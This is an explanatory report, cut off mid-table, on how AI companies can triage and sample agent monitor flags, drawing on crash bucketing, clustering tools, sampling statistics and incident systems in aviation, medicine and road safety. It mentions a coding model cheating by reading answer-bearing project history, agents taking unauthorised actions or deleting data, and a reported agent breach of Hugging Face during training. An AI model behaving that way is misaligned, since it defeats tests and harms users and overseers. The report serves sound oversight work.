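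The user's computer first labels the error with facts such as the program's name and version, the component that failed, and the position of the instruction that was running. In more than 90% of cases, Microsoft already has enough data about errors with that label, so the computer sends only the label and the server adds one to a count. Otherwise the computer also sends details such as a partial copy of its memory. Software on the server then uses about 500 rules of thumb to find the code most likely to be at fault. For example, it always rules out the standard function for copying memory, because the cause of a crash there is always somewhere else.

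A few buckets hold most of the reports. In a trial of Word 2010 among Microsoft's own staff, half of the reports fell into about 0.3% of the buckets, while the rarest quarter of reports were spread across 92% of the buckets. A shorter journal version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large* reports that the top 20 bugs in each Office program accounted for 30% to 50% of that program's errors.

Programmers usually start with the largest bucket. They may also add up all the buckets for one function, since errors in the same function often share a cause. Microsoft's *How many failure reports does a bug have to get before Windows will fix it?* (2010) compares each report to a vote for fixing that failure.

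Ranking AI faults by count alone works poorly because their harm varies so much. Suppose agents send 10,000 malformed calendar requests a day, each of which wastes $1 of somebody's time, and try twice a day to delete a customer database worth $5 million. If the permission check fails to stop 1% of the deletion attempts, the expected daily loss is $10,000 from the calendar requests and $100,000 from the deletions. The company should rank each kind of fault by its number of occurrences multiplied by the expected harm of each.

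The counts can also reveal causes that no single report shows. WER once received many crash reports that seemed to come from a part of Windows that records events. Glerum and colleagues found that 96% of the affected computers had a driver from one outside company, far above that company's market share. The company eventually found the bug in its code. Drug regulators make a similar comparison when they look for side effects.

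### Splitting one cause and merging two

WER can split reports of one bug across several buckets, or merge reports of different bugs into one bucket. Splitting makes a common bug look like several rare ones and causes duplicate work. In the Office trial, 17% of Excel reports and 31% of PowerPoint reports were in a second bucket for a bug that already had one. Between 4% and 10% of each program's reports were alone in their buckets. Glerum and colleagues assume that WER had misfiled all of these, because in their experience real bugs always occur more than once.

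Merging seemed to be rarer. When Microsoft improved its sorting rules, less than 4% of any month's crashes in the core of Windows moved to a new bucket, but that figure includes only the mistakes that the new rules corrected.

Glerum and colleagues tolerate some merging of different bugs into one group because once programmers fix the more common bug, the other will dominate later reports. But an AI company that tolerates malformed calendar requests under an error budget may never fix them. If a group receives 2,000 flags a day, including two attempts to delete a database, a reviewer who opens three of the flags at random has about a 0.3% chance of seeing either attempt. For an AI service, merging different problems is therefore usually a worse mistake than splitting one problem across several groups.

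### Why AI behaviour is harder to group

The same fault in an AI model can produce very different text from one run to the next, whereas the same bug in an ordinary program tends to stop it at the same instruction. An agent that omits the date from a calendar request might apologise and try again in one run, but in another tell the user in Spanish that it has booked the appointment. Different events can also produce the same text. "I couldn't complete that request" might follow either a network failure or a blocked deletion. Bug reports written by people have a milder version of this problem. The main challenge in finding duplicate reports is that they can differ in wording or structure, according to *Triage in Software Engineering*, a review of 234 papers by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025).

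One solution is to record what the agent does rather than what it writes. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes software that runs an agent in an isolated environment and summarises each run by the commands the agent issued, the files it used and the computers it contacted. These summaries are the nearest equivalent to a crash label, and they distinguished runs of different tasks in 92.2% of comparisons. But runs with similar summaries can have different causes. For example, two agents may delete the same file, one because the user asked and the other because it misread a name.

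Another solution is to group actions by purpose. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite each tool call as a short statement of its purpose, because the original text tends to cluster by project. It then maps these statements and highlights areas where one group of runs, such as those of a particular model, has more actions than the others.

In one test, 79 of a coding model's 4,006 actions used a command that shows a project's history, which in this case contained the answers. A reviewer following the software's suggested order would reach the first confirmed case of cheating after about three actions, compared with 29 in random order. Without the rewriting step, it would take about 31, no better than random order. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one such action on its own, it labeled the command a routine step. The action looked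 suspicious only when grouped with similar ones. But comparing groups can't reveal a fault common to all of them, as in the simulated audits, and the reviewer still has to decide whether an unusual pattern is a problem.

### Clio and its successor

Anthropic groups ordinary conversations with a system it originally called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

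1. A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted help with.
2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings are close together.
3. An algorithm called k-means divides the answers into *k* clusters. It assigns each answer to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters settle.
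4. A model reads a sample from each cluster and gives the cluster a title and a summary. Clio then arranges the clusters under broader headings.

Clio assigned 94% of nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But the categories were topics, and conversations on the same topic can go wrong for different reasons. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so 10 million would cost about $4,900 at the same rate. Agent runs would probably cost more because they are often much longer than conversations.

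In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a spam operation. Tamkin and colleagues also used the clusters to check Anthropic's existing monitors, and found that the monitors often flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons as harmful. Correcting such a mistake removes a cluster of false flags at once. On the invented service, where nearly every flag is wrong, this may be the quickest way to reduce how much reviewers have to read.

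Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to its *Clio* (2024). Researchers also combine it with filters and severity scores. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI may disempower its users, screened about 1.5 million Claude interactions down to 110,233 and used cluster summaries and a severity scale from "none" to "severe".

Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups each used the system to analyse about 250,000 conversations without seeing them. One of the resulting studies is *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026). The results depended on how the questions were worded, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could check the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find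 one, however small. It recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

K-means has a similar weakness. It puts every event in some cluster, so the first example of a new fault will often join the nearest existing cluster. To notice new faults, a company should set a maximum distance from existing clusters, beyond which an event starts a new one.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Privacy is part of the reason, because Anthropic removes clusters below a minimum size when it uses the system for research. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy protections, gives 50 conversations as an example of that minimum. Anthropic doesn't apply the minimum in safety investigations. *Urania* (2025) follows Clio's approach but adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the results,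 which also prevents a single alarming conversation from standing out.

### When to reopen a known kind

Once someone has found the cause of a kind of flag, the company can close it by either repairing the fault or deciding to tolerate it. After that, the company can mostly count new flags of that kind instead of reviewing them. WER still collects three memory dumps from each bucket every 30 days by default, and an AI company could likewise keep reading a few flags of each kind.

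The company should reopen a closed kind if its rate rises by more than chance is likely to explain. If flags arrive independently at an average of λ a day, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* flags in a day:

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

If one kind of anomaly averages four flags a day, the chance of exactly 11 in a day is e^(−4) × 4^11 / 11!, or about 0.19%. Adding the chances of 12, 13 and so on gives 0.28% for 11 or more. A count that high would occur by chance about once a year for one kind, but a company that watches 200 such kinds would see one about four times a week.

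| Flags in a day | Chance at the usual rate | False reopenings across 200 such kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or more | 0.28% | 4 a week |
| 12 or more | 0.09% | 1 every 5 or 6 days |
| 13 or more | 0.027% | 1 every 18 days |
| 14 or more | 0.008% | 1 every 2 months |

A limit of 14 keeps false reopenings rare but is slow to detect small changes. If the true rate rose to six a day, the count would reach 14 only about once every nine months. Over 30 days, the company would expect 180 flags instead of 120, an increase of more than five standard deviations. (The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, here about 11.) The company should test monthly totals as well as daily ones. It should compare them with the rate at the time someone closed that kind of event, because each of a series of small increases can look normal beside the last one, as O-ring damage did at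 NASA.

λ has to change with traffic. If the service handles 50% more runs, four flags a day should become six without anything having gone wrong. After a repair λ should be close to zero, so even a few new copies are a warning. If the company expects one copy every ten days, the chance of two or more in a day is less than 0.5%.

Flags are often not independent. Glerum and colleagues report that a single computer sent 27,000 error reports during a malware outbreak. One customer's program could flood an AI service in the same way by repeating a failed request, so the company should also count how many customers a fault affects. Ordinary cycles in volume can also make a common kind of flag look unusual. The daily load on Windows Error Reporting typically varied by about 10% around its average. For a kind with 2,000 flags a day, a 10% change is more than four standard deviations under a Poisson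 model, so a strict Poisson test would keep reopening it. The company might also require a minimum increase, such as 25%, before reopening a kind.

Reviewers should also reopen a kind, whatever its rate, if even one event could do more harm than the reviewer considered when closing it. Suppose a reviewer closed "missing date" after reading only calendar requests. If an agent then leaves the date out of a command to delete old customer records, someone should read that run immediately.

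To apply this rule, reviewers have to record the worst plausible outcome when they close a kind. Software can then check each new copy for simple facts, such as whether the agent had permission to delete data or move money. These facts should come from the agent's permissions and tool calls, because a summary such as "omitted a required field" could describe both the calendar request and the deletion. The rule also limits the damage from merging, because the two attempts to delete a database would go to a reader even if software had grouped them with 1,998 harmless flags.

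### How often will something new appear?

Neither rule applies to a kind of event nobody has seen. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the share of future events that will belong to unseen kinds.

Suppose reviewers read *N* randomly chosen flags, and *N*₁ of them are each the only one of their kind in the sample. The chance that the next flag is of an unseen kind is then about *N*₁/*N*. This estimate comes from treating one of the *N* flags, picked at random, as the next to arrive. That flag is of a new kind only if no other flag in the sample shares its kind, which is true of *N*₁ of the *N* flags.

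The algebra gives the same answer. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of all flags that belong to kind *i*. The chance that *n* flags include none of that kind is (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*, so the expected share of flags in unseen kinds is

*U*ₙ = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*

For a kind to appear exactly once in *N* flags, one flag must belong to it and the other *N* − 1 must not. Any of the *N* flags could be the one, so the expected number of such kinds is

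E[*N*₁] = Σ *N p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*N*−1) = *N* × *U*₍*N*−1₎

Dividing by *N* gives the expected unseen share after *N* − 1 flags, which is almost the same as after *N*. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

If 25 of 10,000 reviewed flags are the only examples of their kind, about 0.25% of later flags will belong to unseen kinds. On the invented service, that is about 25 flags a day, which one person could read in just over four hours. If there are also 300 known kinds, reading three copies of each every 30 days adds 30 flags a day. Two people could read all of these, whereas reading every flag would take 209. They would still have to read the flags from reopened kinds, and they would see serious runs in closed kinds only if one of the rules worked.

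The estimate is uncertain, since the 25 could easily have been 15 or 35 by chance. It also covers only the share of flags that belong to new kinds, not how harmful those flags will be.

A model update can immediately invalidate the estimate, because it may introduce new faults and change how often the old ones occur. New tools or a new type of customer can do the same. After an update, the company should take a new sample and compare it with its list of known kinds. If 20 of the first 1,000 flags match nothing on the list, the share of flags that are new kinds is 2%, eight times the earlier estimate.

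Bursts of the same fault also make the estimate too low. If one customer's program triggers a new fault 500 times in an hour, that fault isn't counted among the kinds seen only once. Counting each fault only once per customer reduces this problem.

Bad grouping can push the estimate in either direction. In the Office trial, 10% of Outlook reports were alone in their buckets, so the Good-Turing estimate would be that one in ten later reports needs a new bucket. But if Glerum and colleagues are right that WER had misfiled those reports, hardly any of them came from a new bug. Merging lowers the estimate, because software that forces every event into an existing cluster cannot detect a new kind. Removing small clusters for privacy also removes the single examples on which the estimate depends.

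Finally, the 10,000 flags are a sample of what the monitor flagged, not of everything the agents did. A new fault that the monitor can't detect will produce no flags, so it won't change the Good-Turing estimate.

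## What can a random sample say about events nobody reads?

Suppose an update leaves the invented service's monitor unable to recognise serious runs, though it still wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Daily flags would fall from about 10,010 to about 10,000. Nobody would notice, because the count often varies by 100 a day by chance. Readers would stop finding serious runs, and their managers might conclude that the agents had improved.

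To find out what a monitor misses, somebody has to examine some of the nearly 10 million runs it doesn't flag. The simplest way to choose them is at random, because that requires no guess about where the missed cases are.

### Failures that raise no alarm

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that runs language models, distinguishes loud failures from silent ones. A loud failure, such as a crash, sets off an alert, and engineers fix it. A silent failure produces a wrong answer but passes every standard health check. In one case, simultaneous requests interfered with one another, and the researchers discovered this only because they were measuring how well the model kept to its assigned persona during a stress test. In ordinary use, the fault would have looked like a vague decline in quality. *FailureAtlas* argues that bug reports contain few silent failures because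 most companies have no way to detect them, not because they are rare.

In Bajaj's collection of public incidents, eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures were silent, compared with none of the four infrastructure failures. The median time to detection was 72 hours for safety and compliance failures and two hours for infrastructure failures.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines silent failures in a personal assistant that Wu runs, which has about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its results to a messaging app. In eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked normal, despite 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

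In one incident, a malformed character made a request fail, and the error messages ended up in the material a language model was supposed to summarise. The model turned them into a confident report about a crisis at Hugging Face that never happened. In the 60-day failure, the operating system blocked a backup. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned nothing, and the diagnostic software recorded the empty results as normal.

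About 70% of the failures were discovered because a person read what the assistant had sent. This supports reading some ordinary output, but the evidence comes from one system with an unusually attentive operator. Wu and an AI collaborator classified the incidents without independent reviewers. The study also excludes faults that the tests caught at once and failures that nobody has noticed yet, so it can't show what share of all failures is silent.

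Many of Wu's failures also affected the output repeatedly. In one, every message from the user got an empty reply for 13 hours. Anyone who reads a few messages will notice a fault like that, but a fault that occurs in one run in a million is much harder to find.

### The rule of three

Suppose the AI company picks 20,000 of its 10 million daily runs at random, a 0.2% sample, and finds nothing serious. If *p* is the share of all runs that are serious, the chance that *n* randomly chosen runs include none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get a 95% upper limit on *p*, statisticians find the value at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

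(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. It works well for samples of more than about 30.

For 20,000 clean runs, the limit is 3/20,000, or one run in 6,667. At 10 million runs a day, up to 1,500 could be serious, which is 150 times the true number. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the daily limit rises to 2,300.

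The 1,500 is a limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, describes how using the limit as an estimate can make a side effect seem more common than it is. This can happen because regulatory guidance recommends the rule for assigning a frequency to side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale.

The company would need 3 million clean runs to bring the limit down to ten serious runs a day. It could reach that number in 150 days by combining daily samples of 20,000, but the total is meaningful only if the rate of serious runs stays the same. If an update changes how the agents behave, the company has to start counting again.

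The limit from a clean sample also depends on how well reviewers detect serious runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing evidence about side effects, advises asking how thorough the methods of detection were whenever a study reports none. If reviewers recognise only a share *r* of the serious runs they see, the limit becomes 3/(*rn*). With *r* at 70%, the limit after 20,000 clean runs is more than 2,100 serious runs a day.

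Reading 20,000 runs a day at 10 minutes each would take 417 people, about twice as many as it would take to read every flag. An AI reviewer could do it for $400 a day at the earlier price of two cents a run. But if the AI reviewer misses the same problems as the monitor, *r* may be close to zero for the runs the company is looking for, and even a very large sample with no problems found would prove little.

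### Estimating a rate and catching a case

A random sample is much better at measuring common faults than at catching rare ones. If 1% of runs contain a fault, about 200 of the 20,000 sampled runs will contain it. That number would usually fall between 172 and 228, so the company could estimate the rate to within about 0.14 percentage points. The estimate would be just as precise if the service handled 100 million runs a day, because precision depends on the number of runs in the sample.

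The chance of catching a particular run depends instead on the share of runs that the company samples. If it samples a share *f*, the chance of including at least one of *k* serious runs is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

| Share sampled | Runs sampled per day | Chance of including any of the 10 serious runs | Upper limit on serious runs per day if the sample is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20,000 | 2% | 1,500 |
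| 1% | 100,000 | 10% | 300 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 40% | 60 |
| 20% | 2,000,000 | 89% | 15 |

(The rule of three slightly overstates the limit when the sample is a large share of all runs.)

Anthropic reportedly uses the lowest of these rates for some internal traffic, and OpenAI uses 5% for activity that its probes clear. If the hypothetical monitor stopped detecting serious runs, a 0.2% sample would include one about every 50 days, after about 500 had occurred. A 5% sample would include one about every two days.

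A single serious run in a sample is a good reason to investigate the cause, but it is poor evidence of how often the problem occurs. Scaling up one serious run among 20,000 gives an estimate of 500 a day, although the true number in this example is ten. This overestimate would occur about seven times a year.

### Reading more where mistakes matter most

With stratified sampling, the company can divide runs into groups, called strata, and read a larger share of the runs in groups where a mistake would do more harm or where the monitor is less certain.

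Suppose the company sorts its unflagged runs by what the agent had permission to do. People then read 1,000 of them, looking for actions the user had not authorised.

| What the agent could do | Runs per day | Runs read | Unauthorised actions found | Runs each find represents | Estimated total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete data or move money | 100,000 | 500 | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Edit files or send messages | 1,900,000 | 300 | 3 | 6,333 | 19,000 |
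| Only look things up | 8,000,000 | 200 | 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 14 | | 61,000 |

Readers found 14 unauthorised actions in 1,000 runs, which seems to suggest a rate of 1.4%, or 140,000 a day. That is far too high, because half of the reading went to the riskiest 1% of runs. To correct for this, the company multiplies the rate in each stratum by that stratum's share of all runs:

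0.01 × 2% + 0.19 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 0.61%

The corrected total is 61,000 a day. A simple random sample of 1,000 runs would have included only about ten by agents that could delete data or move money, too few to learn much about them. Reading 500 of them instead makes the estimated total less reliable. The one anomaly found among the lowest-risk runs represents 40,000 runs, so finding none there would have made the estimate 21,000, and finding two would have made it 101,000.

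Stratification can also improve the chance of catching a serious run. If eight of the ten serious runs were among the 100,000 riskiest, an AI reviewer that read 20,000 runs from that stratum alone would have an 83% chance of reading at least one. If it read 20,000 runs spread evenly across the service, the chance would be 2%. But sampling only the riskiest stratum would teach the company nothing about the others, so it should keep reading a few runs from each in case its guess about the risk is wrong.

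*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines strata with importance sampling. Within each stratum, the method is more likely to select cases that the model seems likely to get wrong. To correct for this, it weights each selected case by *p*/*q*, where *p* is the case's chance of selection in a simple random sample of the stratum and *q* is its actual chance. Weighting can't correct for the absence of cases that have no chance of selection.

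They tested the method on six data sets. On one set of images, where the model made mistakes in about 1% of cases, checking 100 images gave an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 900. The gains were often much smaller. With 50 cases from a breast-cancer data set, the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling, while importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random. On another data set, importance sampling worked better without the strata. The lowest mistake rate in these tests was 0.44%, which is 4,400 times the rate of serious runs on the invented service.

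Flagged runs that software dismisses are worth sampling as a separate stratum. In the cascade described earlier, the investigating agent dismisses about 9,910 flagged runs a day, including 0.9 serious ones. Ten people who together read 480 of these a day would come across a serious run about every 23 days. If they read 480 unflagged runs a day instead, they would wait more than 500 years on average for a serious one.

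### When software releases the wrong cases

In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of mistake in medicine. They used the records of 123 people with lung cancer, 28 of whom had died within two years. A model estimated each patient's risk of dying in that time. A triage rule then released each case without review, flagged it as urgent, or deferred it to a person. The study was retrospective, so the rule affected nobody's care.

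The rule uses conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of plausible outcomes instead of a single prediction. The researchers used patients with known outcomes to set a threshold so that the set should include the true outcome for at least 90% of patients. The rule releases a patient only if survival is the sole outcome in the set.

At first, the rule released no patients from human review. Li and colleagues then adjusted the risk scores to match the death rate among these patients, which was lower than in the model's training data. Across 200 random divisions of the records, the share of patients who needed human review fell on average from 100% to 42.5%, while the share whose set included the true outcome barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. However, the adjusted rule released 39% of the patients who died.

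The 90% target applies to all patients together. Since 22.8% of them died, the rule could misclassify 10/22.8, or 44%, of those who died and still meet the target. When serious cases are rarer, a target for overall accuracy offers even less protection against missing them. A monitor on the invented service that flagged nothing would classify 99.9999% of runs correctly and miss all ten serious ones.

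Li and colleagues also tried setting a separate threshold for patients who died. This lowered the share of those patients released without review to 1.7%, but 95.6% of all patients then needed review. At a 90% target, the rule can't release anyone unless the patients used to set the threshold include at least nine who died, and on average there were only about seven.

The study shows that a lower workload can hide dangerous releases, but not how often this happens. All 200 tests reused the same 123 patients, and the results varied widely from test to test. The researchers had excluded 88 other patients with incomplete records or follow-up. With a second model, the rule released about 41% of the patients who died, both with and without the score adjustment.

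To catch 99% of serious runs with a threshold set this way, an AI company would need at least 99 known examples. The invented service's staff find about eight a day, so they could collect 99 in two weeks. But these would all be runs that the monitor had flagged, and the threshold might not work for the kinds the monitor misses.

### Planting known cases

Serious cases are rare, so a seeded check adds known ones to the stream, as airports do with images of weapons. Suppose the company plants 300 old serious runs among the day's traffic without telling its readers. The monitor flags 294 of them, and the readers recognise 206 of those. On these seeds, the monitor's recall is 98%, the readers' recall on flagged runs is 70%, and their combined recall is 69%. By comparison, a random sample of 20,000 runs a day would include only about seven serious runs in a year.

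The rule of three applies here too. If the monitor catches all 300 seeds, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of runs like them. Staff also need to label the seeds where reviewers can't see the labels, so that nobody pauses a customer's agent because of a seed.

Seeds can also reveal a monitor that has stopped working. Wu tests each new check by deliberately introducing the fault it is meant to detect. When one check failed to react, Wu discovered that 67 checks had been running empty commands for months and reporting a pass every time.

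Seeded checks can mislead because the seeds may not resemble the cases the company needs to catch. Suppose the monitor catches 99% of serious runs that resemble the seeds, which engineers copied from past incidents, but only 20% of a new kind that makes up three of the ten serious runs a day. Its true recall is about 75%, not the 99% measured on the seeds. Readers may also learn to recognise seeds by details such as old dates, and then perform better on them than on real cases.

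Wu's records show how much better checks can do on known faults than on new ones. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them, though they could have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, those checks failed because nobody had thought of that type of problem. Checks that Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15. If Wu had used copies of those incidents as seeds, the new checks would have scored well, but that would have been little evidence of how they would handle the next unfamiliar fault.

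OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack has the same limitation, because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it expanded its monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the alert came more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had originally breached Hugging Face. An unfamiliar attack might not trigger an alert so early. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic and uses red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitors.

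A company can make its seeds harder to detect by asking people who did not build the monitor to invent new cases. It should also add any serious real run that the monitor missed and that was found through a random sample or a customer's complaint. Copies of runs the monitor has already caught can't provide these examples of what it misses.

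## How do aviation, medicine and the law choose what to investigate?

A customer's complaint can reveal a serious run that the monitor missed. Aviation and medicine have relied on reports from people for decades, and they now receive far more than they can investigate. In US aviation, analysts still read every report but analyse only some in full. Drug regulators use statistics to decide which reports deserve attention, and hospitals in England plan in advance which kinds of incident to investigate. Laws on AI mostly require companies to report only events above a threshold of harm.

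### Aviation: reading every report

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

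The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, then paid for the national Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in 1976. The pilots' association AOPA explains in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that NASA runs the system because the FAA recognised that people would not confide in the agency that could punish them. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days.

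ASRS generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, about as many as the invented AI service's monitor flags in a day. Its staff handle them in four steps:

1. An analyst with experience in the relevant branch of aviation screens each report.
2. If a report describes a hazard that someone may need to fix, ASRS sends an alert to the organisation responsible.
3. Analysts match reports of the same event and choose some for full analysis. They code the details of these and may phone the reporter with questions.
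4. They remove anything that could identify the reporter, and add the most useful reports to a public database.

In 50 years ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports and issued about 8,150 alerts, or one for every 280 reports. The rate was similar in February 2026, when it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures.

People can still read every report partly because a pilot or mechanic has already decided that each event was worth writing up, whereas a monitor can easily flag thousands of harmless runs. A pilot can also explain what the crew misunderstood, while an agent's log seldom includes such an explanation.

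ASRS has weaknesses, however. NASA warns users of the *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports. Many people never report, and those who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report, so the number of reports about a hazard doesn't show how common it is. NASA can alert an airport to a confusing sign but can't make the airport replace it. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. NASA's best evidence for the system is the changes it helped bring about, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight.

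### Medicine: looking for unusual pairs

Doctors, patients and drug companies send regulators reports of suspected side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration alone receives roughly two million a year. A single report proves little, because people who take medicine are often ill and may develop a new problem for some other reason. Regulators therefore also use disproportionality analysis, which looks for drugs and reactions that appear together in reports more often than expected.

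One common measure is the reporting odds ratio. Suppose a regulator has two million reports, of which 1,000 concern a new drug:

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | *a* = 20 | *b* = 980 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 4,000 | *d* = 1,995,000 |

The ratio compares the odds that a report mentions liver injury for the new drug with the same odds for all other drugs:

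ROR = (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*) = *ad*/*bc* = (20 × 1,995,000) / (980 × 4,000) ≈ 10.2

To allow for chance, statisticians calculate a 95% confidence interval:

exp[ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)]

Here the interval runs from about 6.5 to 15.9. Under a common rule, a pair counts as a possible signal if it has at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1. This pair easily passes. If only three of the 1,000 reports had mentioned liver injury, the ratio would have been 1.5 and the interval 0.5 to 4.7, so the pair would not have passed.

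An expert can then read the 20 reports instead of two million. The expert checks whether each injury began after the patient started taking the drug, whether the patient recovered after stopping, and whether something else could explain the injury. If the expert still suspects the drug, researchers can test that suspicion with medical records or a new study.

Most signals turn out to have familiar explanations. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) describes screening British reports about 15 new drugs with a closely related ratio, which produced 481 signals. About 70% were known side effects, and another 13% probably came from the patients' underlying diseases. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. That is a manageable number, and a far better yield than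 reading reports at random.

The regulator has counted reports without knowing how many people took the drug or how many injuries went unreported, so a ratio of 10.2 doesn't mean that the drug makes liver injury ten times as likely. News coverage of a few liver injuries could prompt doctors to report more of them and push up the ratio. Another drug can also hide a signal. If 40,000 of the other reports were about one older drug and all 40,000 described liver injury, *c* would rise to 44,000 and *d* would fall to 1,955,000. The new drug's ratio would drop to 0.9, although its own reports were unchanged.

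An AI company could use the same method to find faults that are unusually common with a particular tool or model version. It would have an advantage over drug regulators because it also knows how many runs used each tool or version. If agents paid twice in 10 of the 5,000 runs that used a new payment tool, the company could compare that 0.2% rate with the old tool's.

### Why England's NHS dropped its severity threshold

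Staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) record more than two million patient safety incidents a year. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Carl Macrae, who studies safety and risk, argued that healthcare had copied incident reporting from aviation but paid too much attention to how many reports it collected and too little to what it learned from them. Airlines use reports mainly to identify risks that deserve an inquiry. Hospitals often told staff to report everything, and managers treated the totals as a measure of safety. But a high total can be a good sign, as it was in the better-led nursing units.

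Until recently, NHS hospitals decided which incidents to investigate largely by severity. The Serious Incident Framework of 2015 required them to investigate incidents above a set threshold. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (PSIRF) abolished both the "Serious Incident" category and its threshold. Hospitals began to adopt PSIRF in autumn 2023, according to Patient Safety Learning, a charity that has reviewed 13 of their plans.

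NHS England says it made the change mainly because the threshold depended on subjective definitions of harm and because hospitals were repeatedly investigating similar incidents from which they could learn little new. Staff who spend weeks on yet another investigation of the same kind of fall have less time to prevent falls.

Each hospital now studies its own incidents, complaints and improvement work, and publishes a plan for how it will respond to different kinds of incident. It may investigate a single case whose causes it doesn't understand, or review many similar cases together. It need not investigate an incident individually if it meets certain conditions:

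- The hospital and the local body that oversees it are satisfied that the hospital is managing the risk, or is already working on the known causes.
- The hospital is monitoring whether its safety measures work.
- Staff still record the incident and talk to the people it affected.

Some investigations are still compulsory, including those into deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care. The definition of a patient safety incident includes events that could have harmed a patient, so a near miss with unfamiliar causes may receive more attention than a familiar kind of injury.

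This resembles the rule for closing a known kind of flag, and it carries the same risk. If a hospital wrongly believes it is managing a problem, as NASA did with the O-rings, it may stop investigating the incidents that would reveal the mistake. Monitoring whether the safety measures work is therefore the most important condition, and probably the easiest to neglect.

Evidence on whether PSIRF makes patients safer is limited. Seventeen healthcare providers tested an early version, and an independent evaluation found widespread support for it. HSSIB, the national body that investigates patient safety, also found that staff liked the new approach but needed more resources and support to apply it consistently (*Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift*, 2025). In a response published with HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, NHS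 England promised better training and more help for the bodies that oversee hospitals. Staff approval is weak evidence that patients are safer, because busy people may welcome fewer compulsory investigations whether or not care improves. A larger, nationally funded study of PSIRF's impact began in May 2022. General practices are also piloting the framework, and the Health Innovation Network's *Piloting the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) in General Practice (GP)* (2026) evaluates the second year.

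### When a car company has to report a crash

The most detailed legal threshold for AI in everyday use applies to cars. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has required named companies to report certain crashes. The rules distinguish automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, from "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises.

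At first, companies had to report any automated vehicle crash that caused injury or property damage, according to the law firm Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). NHTSA narrowed this duty in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025. For a crash to be reportable, the automated system must have been on at some point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

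| Most serious result | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
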